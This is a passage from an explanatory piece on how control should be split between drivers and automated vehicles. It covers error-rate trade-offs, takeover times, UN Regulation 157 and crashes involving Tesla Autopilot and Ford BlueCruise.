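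The choice does depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the familiar conditions of the example, the machine should respond as long as a miss is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Braking for a bag does very little harm on an empty road, but with a lorry close behind it could do nearly as much harm as hitting a steel plate. The driver's lower rate of false alarms could then matter more.

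The frequency of hazards also matters. If fewer than about one in 18,000 situations contained a real hazard, the same machine's false alarms would do more harm than its better detection prevented. This is one reason to let automatic braking act only when a collision is very likely.

Uncertainty enters the inequality only through the error rates of the human and the machine, so it favours whichever has the smaller increase in errors. Cummings's table gives the most uncertain tasks to people because she expects machines' error rates to rise faster as uncertainty grows, and the inequality shows how much that assignment depends on her being right.

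Parasuraman and Sheridan also contributed to the paper that advises leaving high-risk decisions to people. The two papers are compatible if the lumberjack effect holds for drivers, because a driver who may have to take over should then keep making decisions beforehand. But this helps only if the driver would have enough time to act.

### Letting both respond

The inequality compares a driver with a machine, but a car can also let both brake. The next table continues the example, with the added assumptions that the driver brakes unnecessarily in 1 of every 10,000 harmless situations and the machine in 6, and that their mistakes are independent. The figures are weighted errors per million situations, with each false alarm counted as 1.

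| Who can make the car brake | Familiar, enough time | Unfamiliar, enough time | Unfamiliar, little time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 10,100 | 10,100 | 90,100 |
| Machine only | 1,600 | 30,600 | 30,600 |
| Either one | 800 | 3,700 | 27,700 |
| Only both together | 10,900 | 37,000 | 93,000 |

Letting either the car or the driver brake alone gives the lowest loss in all three conditions, because a hazard then causes harm only if both miss it. Automatic emergency braking works this way with an attentive driver. Requiring both to agree gives the highest loss in all three, so a car that needed its driver's approval before braking would be worse than one that relied on the driver alone.

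The advantage of letting either the driver or the machine brake is smaller in practice than the table shows. Fog can hide the same pedestrian from both the driver and the cameras, and a driver who trusts the machine may watch the road less. Steering is also harder to combine than braking, because the car can't follow both if the driver steers left and the machine steers right.

When a person checks a machine's alarms, designers have to decide how sensitive the machine should be. *Systems with Human Monitors* models the person and the machine as two imperfect observers whose errors partly overlap. Engineers usually choose the sensitivity that gives the machine alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. The analysis shows that this setting is not the best for the two together, because their joint performance also depends heavily on how the person responds to alarms. Engineers therefore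 have to take the person into account while they are designing the machine.

### Giving the machine authority when time is short

Whether a person or a machine should perform a function can change within seconds. Inagaki therefore argues for adaptive automation, which shifts functions between the two according to criteria set in advance. His main example is a pilot whose engine fails during take-off.

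Before each take-off, the crew works out a speed called V1. If an engine fails, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin stopping the aircraft. The alert may also be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

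Inagaki built a mathematical model of the expected loss after an alert, and found that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide:

- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate.
- In between, the choice depends on the circumstances.

Hesitating at low speed does little harm because most of the runway is still ahead, but near V1 each moment of hesitation uses up runway that the aircraft would need to stop.

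Another solution is to help the pilot decide faster. An "Engine failure" alert means the pilot should stop if it comes before V1 and continue if it comes after, so pilots have to interpret it under pressure. The display could show "Abort" or "Go" instead. In experiments with Takae and Moray, Inagaki found that a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as moving authority between pilot and computer did.

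Inagaki's proposal conflicts with the principle of human-centred automation, under which only the person may decide when control passes between person and computer. He quotes the engineer William Rouse, who pointed out that people are least able to manage an aid when they most need one. The experiments Inagaki reviews had mixed results. In one, people managed resources more efficiently if they decided when to switch on the automation. In another, letting the computer decide worked better when the workload could change suddenly. A third found that tired people were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to. Sudden changes and tired people are common on the road, so the last two results seem more relevant to driving.

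A compromise is to let the person act for as long as possible. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and pulls up itself. A car can similarly warn the driver first and brake at the last moment, which it can calculate from its speed, its braking power and the distance to the object.

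People also need to know in advance which instruction has priority. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) includes the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002. The crew of a Russian airliner received an automatic instruction to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller. The other aircraft was also descending, following an instruction from its own automatic system, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

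Although the controller could see both aircraft on his screen, he did not know what the automatic systems had told the crews, and the systems had coordinated their advice with each other. The International Civil Aviation Organization later clarified that pilots must follow the automatic instruction when it conflicts with the controller's.

Inagaki warns that what works in aircraft may not work in cars, because many drivers have little training and may not fully understand their car's automation. Suppose a car is following another vehicle on adaptive cruise control when a third vehicle cuts in between them. The driver may think the system has detected the third vehicle and wait for it to brake. If the system is still following the vehicle further ahead, neither the driver nor the system brakes in time. To prevent this, Inagaki says the display should show the driver which vehicle the system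 has recognised.

### Can people keep control of a highly automated machine?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks that this whole way of dividing authority starts from a mistake. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that more automation does not have to mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and gives examples of each combination:

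| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Surgical robots that let a surgeon cut more precisely |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

He says that designers should often aim for both high automation and high human control, especially in complex, poorly understood tasks. He criticises the SAE levels for assuming that a driver must lose control as the car gains it.

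But Shneiderman makes an exception for rapid action. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, so it needs high automation and low human control. Because mistakes are so serious in these cases, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of the devices in use. He also accepts more computer control where conditions are standardised, as in a lift shaft.

Shneiderman warns against both too much automation and too much human control. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Excessive human control can also be deadly, for instance when nothing prevents a drunk driver from starting a car. For this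 reason, Shneiderman supports breath-test locks and systems that stop train drivers from taking curves too fast.

Shneiderman is right that people can control some things while a machine controls others. A passenger can choose the route and ask the car to drive more cautiously, even if the car does all the braking. But when a person and a machine give conflicting commands at the same moment, one must override the other, and the trade-off he calls unnecessary is real. His exception for rapid action covers many of these cases. So his approach is more useful for earlier decisions, such as how fast to drive and how much distance to keep, which determine how much time there will be to react in an emergency.

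He also expects that drivers will eventually have less control and regional centres will supervise cars more, rather like air traffic control. He suggests starting with modest changes, such as automatic slowing, and refining them until cars reach that point.

Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, takes the firmer position that people must keep the final decision because AI alone will be unable to handle many complex or unfamiliar situations in the foreseeable future. This is reasonable for decisions that can wait, but having the final decision will not help a driver who is looking elsewhere and has two seconds to react.

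### Sharing control or handing it over

de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate whether a driver and a machine should work at the same time or take turns. In shared control they do the same task together. In traded control, one of them does the task until the other takes over.

The shared control they discuss is haptic, meaning it works through touch. A motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the software has chosen. The driver feels the push and can go along with it or resist. Automatic emergency braking is a form of traded control, because the machine takes over the brakes. The same car can use both, for example if the driver shares the steering while adaptive cruise control sets the speed.

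Supporters of shared control want to keep drivers active enough to notice when the machine makes a mistake. A driver who already has both hands on the wheel can correct the steering without first taking over. Critics reply that shared control improves only slightly on manual driving. Supporters say that improving routine performance was never the aim. De Winter and colleagues found only a few studies that compared shared control with traded control.

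They end their debate by agreeing that traded control works better in surroundings of low complexity, and shared control in those of medium complexity. That seems plausible. On a quiet motorway, the machine can manage alone and a person would add little. On a busier road, it may need correcting so often that someone should already be steering. But available time matters too. The child who runs out from behind a parked car is a case for traded control even on a complicated street, because there is so little time to react.

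Sharing control at the same time can also be dangerous, because the human and the automation may work against each other. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He then tried to land without properly cancelling the command, pushing the nose down while the autopilot worked to raise it. The aircraft crashed, killing 264 people. In a car, a steering motor weak enough for the driver to overpower would avoid such a struggle, but it couldn't override a driver who was steering the wrong way.

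### When nobody knows the probabilities

The biggest weakness of comparing expected costs is that the error rates may be unknown in the cases that matter. Inagaki quotes Sheridan himself, who wrote in 2002 that the data needed to compare people with machines depend on the context and are "mostly unavailable". The NRC's failure rates for reactor operators and automatic controls were only planning assumptions.

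Engineers may need only a few dozen tests for a familiar hazard. In the example, an attentive driver should respond if the machine misses more than about 9.5 percent of hazards. If the machine detected the hazard in every one of about 30 independent tests, engineers could be 95 percent confident that its miss rate was below that threshold. But this holds only for situations like those tested. A car that handles 30 staged road closures perfectly might still fail at one with a hand-painted sign. Engineers cannot take a representative sample of situations nobody has thought of, and measuring how drivers would perform in them is equally hard.

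Another difficulty is that some hazards are a matter of degree. A child walking near the kerb is more of a hazard than one standing in a garden, but less of one than a child in the road. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, allow for this by giving both the hazard and the response a value between 0 and 1. If the child near the kerb counts as 0.7 and the car slows down a little, which counts as 0.4, the response is a hit to the degree 0.4 and a miss to the degree 0.3. The car therefore gets some credit for slowing down. This method does not help with the dark object on the freeway, because that object is either a bag or a steel plate, not something in between.

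The inequality shows how precisely the probabilities must be known to make a decision. When the driver has almost no time and misses 90 percent of hazards, the machine should respond unless it misses more than about 89 percent, so a very rough estimate of its miss rate is enough. The machine's false alarms must also stay within limits. If it missed 30 percent of hazards, the driver should respond instead if the machine braked unnecessarily in about 6 percent more harmless situations than the driver did. When there is enough time and the machine's miss rate could be anywhere between 1 and 30 percent, the estimate is too vague to show who should respond. Not knowing the probabilities therefore matters most when there is time to spare, and then the car can often slow down or stop while someone finds out more.

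Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One possible rule is to choose the action whose worst result is least bad, which requires no probabilities. Under this rule, a car travelling slowly outside a school should brake for anything that might be a child, since the worst result of braking is probably a minor collision from behind. On the freeway, either braking or carrying on could kill someone, so the rule is much less useful.

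All of these calculations treat the probability of a hazard as fixed, whoever is in charge, and leave out what the driver or machine did before the hazard appeared. But a car that slows down near a school will need fewer emergency responses.

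## How long do drivers need to take back control, and how well do they do it?

A driver in a conditionally automated car may be reading or watching a film when the takeover request comes. Engineers therefore have to decide how early the car should issue the request and what it should do if nobody responds. Average takeover times are a poor guide to how early the request should come, because the slowest drivers also need enough time to respond.

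Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, call the distinction between partial and conditional automation "highly technical and highly tenuous". They ask how someone who has not been watching the road is supposed to know what to do.

### From the signal to steady driving

A takeover has several steps, some of which overlap:

1. The car sounds a tone, shows a message or vibrates the seat.
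2. The driver looks up from the phone or book and then at the road.
3. The driver puts down whatever they are holding and moves their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.
4. The driver works out what is happening, checks the mirrors and decides what to do.
5. The driver brakes or steers deliberately, which ends the takeover time.
6. The driver completes the manoeuvre and settles into steady driving.

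Researchers need to distinguish deliberate steering from a driver merely putting a hand on the wheel. *Take over!*, a 2013 simulator study by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, counted an input as deliberate if the driver turned the wheel by at least 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal at least 10 percent of the way. Many later studies use the same thresholds.

Drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control, according to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. A car at 130 km/h covers about 98 metres in that time. The paper's 520 averages, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions, range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers must vary even more.

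The slowest group received a takeover request with a 60-second countdown, so its members had no reason to hurry. In experiments that compared longer and shorter time budgets, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues think motivation largely explains this, since drivers who have time to wait check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over. A long takeover time therefore doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have responded faster.

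### Urgent takeovers

Gold and colleagues tested drivers who did have to hurry. Their simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the driver searched for symbols on a screen. The vehicle in front then swerved aside and revealed a crash blocking the lane. The takeover request came either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would have reached the crash. A comparison group drove the same route manually, with no warning sound.

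| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, mean (standard deviation) | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First deliberate steering, mean (standard deviation) | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |
| Mean acceleration in the manoeuvre, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Mean acceleration in the manoeuvre, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The acceleration figures combine braking and sideways movement. A high value means the driver was using much of the tyres' grip, so the car was closer to skidding. People who had just taken over manoeuvred two to three times as hard as those who had been driving all along. Some drivers given 5 seconds to take over stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. With either time budget, most drivers did not look over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have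 hit a car in their blind spot.

Drivers with a 7-second warning had about 4.1 seconds left after their first input. Manual drivers who saw the crash 5 seconds ahead had slightly less, about 3.8 seconds, but manoeuvred more gently. Lack of time therefore cannot fully explain the difference. The manual drivers already knew roughly what was around them. Bainbridge described the same advantage in plant operators who had been controlling the process themselves.

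This comparison included very few drivers. The 5-second manual group had only five, and the 3.8-second figure excludes one who had steered before the crash came into view. All the participants were BMW employees, mostly young, and the researchers had told those in the automated car that the system was flawless. Even so, the difference between manual and automated driving was large with both time budgets.

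### Unhurried takeovers

Many takeovers on real roads would not be emergencies. When a car is approaching its motorway exit, for example, the need for a driver is predictable minutes in advance. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied this kind of takeover with 26 drivers, who either monitored the simulated car or read a newspaper. Reading made their responses slower and more variable.

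Drivers travelling at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that the median time was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what the driver had been doing.

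Eriksson cautions against using a 7-second warning from emergency experiments for routine handovers. Drivers who feel rushed may swerve or brake harshly. That is acceptable if they are avoiding a crash, but it creates a new danger before an ordinary exit.

### The slowest drivers

Takeover times are usually skewed, with most drivers fairly close together and a few much slower. A time budget based on the average can therefore seem generous but be too short for some drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) lists an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for skewed data, about 8 percent would need more than 7 seconds and about 1 percent more than 10.

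This estimate covers only the first input, and it is least reliable for very slow responses. These are rare, but Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may depend on such extreme cases, like a driver who has fallen asleep. Some experiments also left out participants who never responded, which makes their averages look better than they should. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot show what time budget is safe.

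Drivers may also need much longer to drive normally again. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people play a trivia game on a tablet while a simulated car drove. After physically taking over, the drivers needed 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving. According to Schwarz and colleagues, a 2014 study by Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers took around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilise the car completely. Their steering was steadier when the handover came at regular intervals than when it depended on how long they had been looking away.

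The next table converts these times into distances at 130 km/h, assuming that the car doesn't slow down.

| Time | What it represents | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | Average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis | 98 m |
| 7 s | Time budget used in many experiments | 253 m |
| 10 s | Time that Mercedes-Benz gave drivers to respond | 361 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest unhurried takeover in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 928 m |
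| 40 s | Upper figure for fully stable control in Merat's study | 1,444 m |

A driver whose steering is still slightly unsteady after 30 seconds won't necessarily crash. But a narrow lane through roadworks would be risky at that point, and that is the sort of place where an automated car might hand back control.

### Phones, alarms and practice

Holding a phone or tablet delays a takeover much more than looking at a fixed screen. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence about causes than comparing different studies:

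| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Even so, the car should request a takeover with a sound or vibration, since a driver watching a film can miss an icon. Zhang and colleagues also advise against handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display instead.

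Drivers took back control about a second faster the second time, but practice is hard to arrange. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so their averages include practiced attempts. The reaction times of an owner who rarely has to take over may be closer to those of a first attempt than to the average in these experiments.

Heavy traffic can slow drivers more than talking on the phone does. In another experiment included in the review by Liang and colleagues, young drivers took 2.58 seconds to take back control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. When they were talking on the phone, the times were 2.76 and 3.66 seconds. Heavy traffic therefore added about 0.9 seconds, and talking added less than 0.2. Drivers also need more room to manoeuvre in heavy traffic, so the same time budget is less likely to be enough.

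Age had no consistent effect on takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, even though simple reactions slow with age. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they could wait, or by becoming less absorbed in other activities.

### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, which may make them slower to respond. But they also know they are in an experiment and probably expect something to happen, which would have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect, such as the finding that holding a phone delays drivers, is more likely to carry over to real roads than the exact number of seconds.

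The few results from real cars are consistent with drivers responding quickly to urgent requests. In an American test-track study described by Schwarz and colleagues, drivers responded to an urgent alert in 2.3 seconds on average, or 2.1 seconds when there was also a visible threat. They took 17 seconds to respond to a staged alert, which first told them to prepare.

Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. They take the gap between this and Zhang's 2.72 seconds as a sign that simulators and real cars can give different results. But the people in the manufacturers' cars were probably test drivers who were supposed to be watching the road. If so, their average is a poor guide to how quickly an owner who is reading would take over, whether in a simulator or on a motorway.

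A bigger limitation of simulator and test-track experiments is that in nearly all of them the car detects its limit and warns the driver. Schwarz and colleagues say they did not examine cars that fail to issue a takeover request, which they call a particularly concerning failure. If a conditionally automated car failed to detect a closed freeway, as the Waymos near Burlingame did, a driver who could take over in two seconds might never be warned.

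### What Regulation 157 requires

United Nations Regulation 157, which also contains the two driver models for judging preventable crashes, calls the takeover request a "transition demand". The regulation originally allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, and an amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The car has to check that the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available to respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, have indicated otherwise within the last 30 seconds. A driver may look away, then, but may not sleep. The takeover goes as follows:

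1. When something unexpected takes the car beyond its limits, it issues a transition demand as soon as it detects the problem. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to be able to stop in time if nobody responds.
2. The car continues to drive, and may slow down.
3. After 4 seconds at the latest, it must escalate the warning, which then has to include something the driver can feel.
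4. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It may not begin earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, unless there is a severe failure.
5. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the first 10 seconds after the demand if it keeps its speed, and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². It takes about 19 seconds to stop and travels about 524 metres in that time. At 60 km/h, it needs only about 200 metres.

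A car travelling at 130 km/h that first detects an obstacle 200 metres ahead cannot give its driver 10 seconds' notice. For this reason, the regulation requires the car itself to brake or steer when a collision is imminent. With a response time of half a second and hard braking at 7 m/s², the car could stop in about 111 metres. A driver who took 2.7 seconds to take over would need about 191 metres with the same braking, and might well swerve instead.

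This answers much of the objection that people are too slow to serve as a backup. Under Regulation 157, the driver takes over when the car can no longer continue, for which there is normally time, and is not the backup for a sudden obstacle that the car has recognised. But this works only if the car detects the obstacle and can keep driving for those 10 seconds after reaching a limit.

Stopping is also only partial protection, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it. If the earlier estimate for older drivers who had been reading is roughly right, the car would begin to stop after about one in 80 requests for such drivers to take over.

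A bad takeover may be more dangerous than no takeover at all. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stays in its lane as it slows down. A startled driver who grabs the wheel may switch off a system that was working properly, much as the operators at Three Mile Island cut back cooling that was working. The regulation reduces this risk by requiring the car to guard against accidental steering and, in some cases, to check that the driver is looking at the road. Neither measure can confirm that the driver has understood the situation.

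Carsten and Martens want the car's displays and controls to spare people slow, knowledge-based reasoning wherever possible. That is sensible for a takeover, but a driver who has just looked up and has 10 seconds to understand the situation will find this hardest in the cases where Cummings wants to keep people involved.

### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

One response to these differences between drivers is to give everyone a long warning. Liang and colleagues review experiments whose recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds, and elderly drivers in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. But drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then worsen if it becomes unnecessarily long.

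One proposal is for the car to predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer for the manoeuvre. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) develops this proposal using a simulator study with 57 drivers. Each driver took over nine times at 100 km/h, with three levels of traffic and three levels of a memory task. The request to take over always came when the car was 7 seconds from a crash. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and felt more at risk.

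After each takeover, the participants said how much more or less time they would have liked. Liang and colleagues used the answers to set the time budget T for a driver with predicted takeover time t:

T = t + 6.35 seconds if t is at most 3 seconds

T = t + 5.30 seconds if t is more than 3 seconds

A driver expected to respond in 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one expected to need 6 seconds would get 11.3. The average difference between the time given and the time drivers said they wanted was 13 percent smaller with this rule than with a fixed 7 seconds.

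Around the 3-second mark, the rule can give a slower driver less time. Someone with a predicted time of 3 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while someone with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. A smooth formula would avoid this. The rule's advantage over a fixed 7 seconds is also unsurprising, because most participants had said 7 seconds was too short. A fairer test would compare the rule with a longer fixed budget, such as the 10 seconds that Liang and colleagues say Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers.

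The evidence for the best buffer has a more serious problem. Liang and colleagues found that drivers performed best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over. But every driver had 7 seconds to start with, so the drivers with the longest buffers were the ones who responded within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have driven better because they were more alert or had an easier situation. The experiment cannot show that slower drivers would do equally well if the car gave them more time.

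The researchers acknowledge that nobody in the experiment tried the adaptive system, and they intend it only for takeovers that are not urgent. It also requires the car to predict the driver's response before asking them to take over. Cameras can show whether a driver is holding a phone or has closed their eyes, which would help, but they are less likely to identify the one driver in a hundred who will be unusually slow for no visible reason.

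If the same information shows that the driver is holding a tablet, the car can simply ask them to put it down a few minutes before a difficult stretch, or it can slow down earlier. Slowing from 130 to 80 km/h increases the time it takes to cover 250 metres from about 7 seconds to 11, which helps even if the prediction about the driver is wrong.

### Carmakers retreat

Conditional automation has reached few customers. Honda leased 100 cars with it in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. BMW added a similar system to its 7 Series in Germany in 2024. These systems started as aids for motorway traffic jams and were limited to 60 km/h in Germany. At the end of 2024, Germany approved the Mercedes system for speeds up to 95 km/h, under restrictive conditions.

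Several companies then scaled back their plans. In February 2025 Stellantis, the owner of Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, announced a system for speeds up to 60 km/h. Reuters reported in August that year that the company had shelved it because of high costs, technical challenges and doubts about demand. In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, and the German newspaper Handelsblatt gave weak demand and high costs as the reasons. BMW reportedly decided to drop its system from the revised 7 Series.

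None of these companies gave slow takeovers as the reason, but allowing for them adds to the cost. A car that must keep driving for 10 seconds after a fault and then stop safely needs backup brakes, steering and power. Buyers paid for this equipment but could use the automated driving mainly in traffic jams on certain motorways.

Other companies still think drivers will pay for a system that lets them take their eyes off the road. General Motors has announced an "eyes-off" system for the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, and Ford plans one for the same year. In December 2025, China approved its first two conditionally automated models, from Changan and from BAIC's Arcfox brand. Changan's car may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing, and Arcfox's at up to 80 km/h in Beijing, both only on designated roads.

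Mercedes has turned to a Level 2 system that can steer on city streets as well as motorways. It works in far more places than Drive Pilot did, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

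## Can drivers be relied on to supervise a car that steers itself?

Level 2 systems, like the one Mercedes has turned to, may give no warning before they fail, because software that has not detected a stopped vehicle cannot warn the driver about it. The driver then has to see the vehicle, realise that the car is not going to brake, and act. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of malfunctioning systems, concludes that drivers are generally unsuited to this task if they have to discover the fault by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing.

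### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge gave three reasons to expect this in her 1983 paper on industrial plants. The first is that attention fades. In the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments, people watched a pointer tick round a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. Bainbridge concluded that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is too strong for Mackworth's figures, since people still noticed about three jumps in four, but a driver who missed one stopped car in four would not be a safe backup.

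An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants try to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her second reason is that unused skills decay, especially fine control and timing. A formerly skilled operator who has only been monitoring may overcorrect, and then have to correct the overcorrection. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that later operators would never acquire the skills of those who had worked manually, the same concern The Economist raised about younger airline pilots.

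Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. If the computer processes more information than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't check each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

This last argument applies less well to cars. A driver can't check how the software calculates a path, but can recognise a parked fire engine at least as well as the software does. A road is also more interesting to watch than Mackworth's dial. In principle, a driver can therefore supervise a car if they are watching the road and ready to act.

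### Looking without expecting to act

Drivers supervising an automated car can watch the road and still fail to avoid a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable but imperfect automated car. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes.

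With only 76 drivers, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 percent. It might also differ on a public road, since people on a test track may assume the researchers would not let them hit anything dangerous. Some may also have judged the bag harmless. Even so, the experiment shows that a driver can pass every check on eyes and hands and still not respond.

*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) offers one explanation, which describes driving as continual prediction. On this theory, the brain predicts what it will sense next and tries to keep its prediction errors small. Someone driving manually who sees a stopped car growing larger knows that they will hit it unless they brake. Someone who expects their car to brake by itself is not surprised by the same sight, because a stopped car also grows larger before an automated car slows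 down.

A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake for an obstacle can be left with little time to intervene, even if the obstacle was in view all along. At 70 mph, a car that normally brakes gently, at 3 m/s², starts to slow 5.2 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. A driver who has to stop by braking hard, at 7 m/s², must start at least 2.2 seconds before. The driver therefore has 3 seconds to notice that the car hasn't slowed, decide to intervene and press the pedal. If the car normally brakes at 4 m/s², the driver has only 1.7 seconds, barely longer than an attentive person takes to brake for a sudden obstacle.

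Automatic steering may also weaken the link between looking and moving. When people steer, where they look helps guide their hands, but *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that this link breaks down when the car steers. It cites an experiment in which drivers who had been using automatic steering were less stable after taking over and came closer to a collision.

### What drivers did before Autopilot crashes

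Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with adaptive cruise control. In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the regulator describes its review of 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

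| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Investigators also had data on what the driver did in 135 crashes. In 82 percent of them the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 percent the driver steered that late or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. At an earlier stage of the investigation, Fortune (2022) reported that many had their hands on the wheel, as in Victor's experiment.

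The 82 percent comes from reported crashes, which leave out most Autopilot drivers who braked in time, so it does not measure the share of all Autopilot drivers who fail to respond. But the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in more than half of the measured cases, so slow reflexes cannot explain most of these crashes.

In another 111 crashes, drivers had apparently switched off the automatic steering without realising it. They had turned the wheel enough to cancel the steering, but the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering was cancelled. In the other makers' cars that NHTSA tested, the steering assistance paused when the driver steered and then resumed. Tesla's design can discourage drivers from steering at all. NHTSA called the company an outlier for combining weak checks on the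 driver with a system that people could use so widely.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot, acknowledging that the system's controls might not be sufficient in some circumstances. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, but opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the updated software had also crashed.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

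Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on selected highways while a camera monitors where they are looking. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 in which neither the driver nor the car braked.

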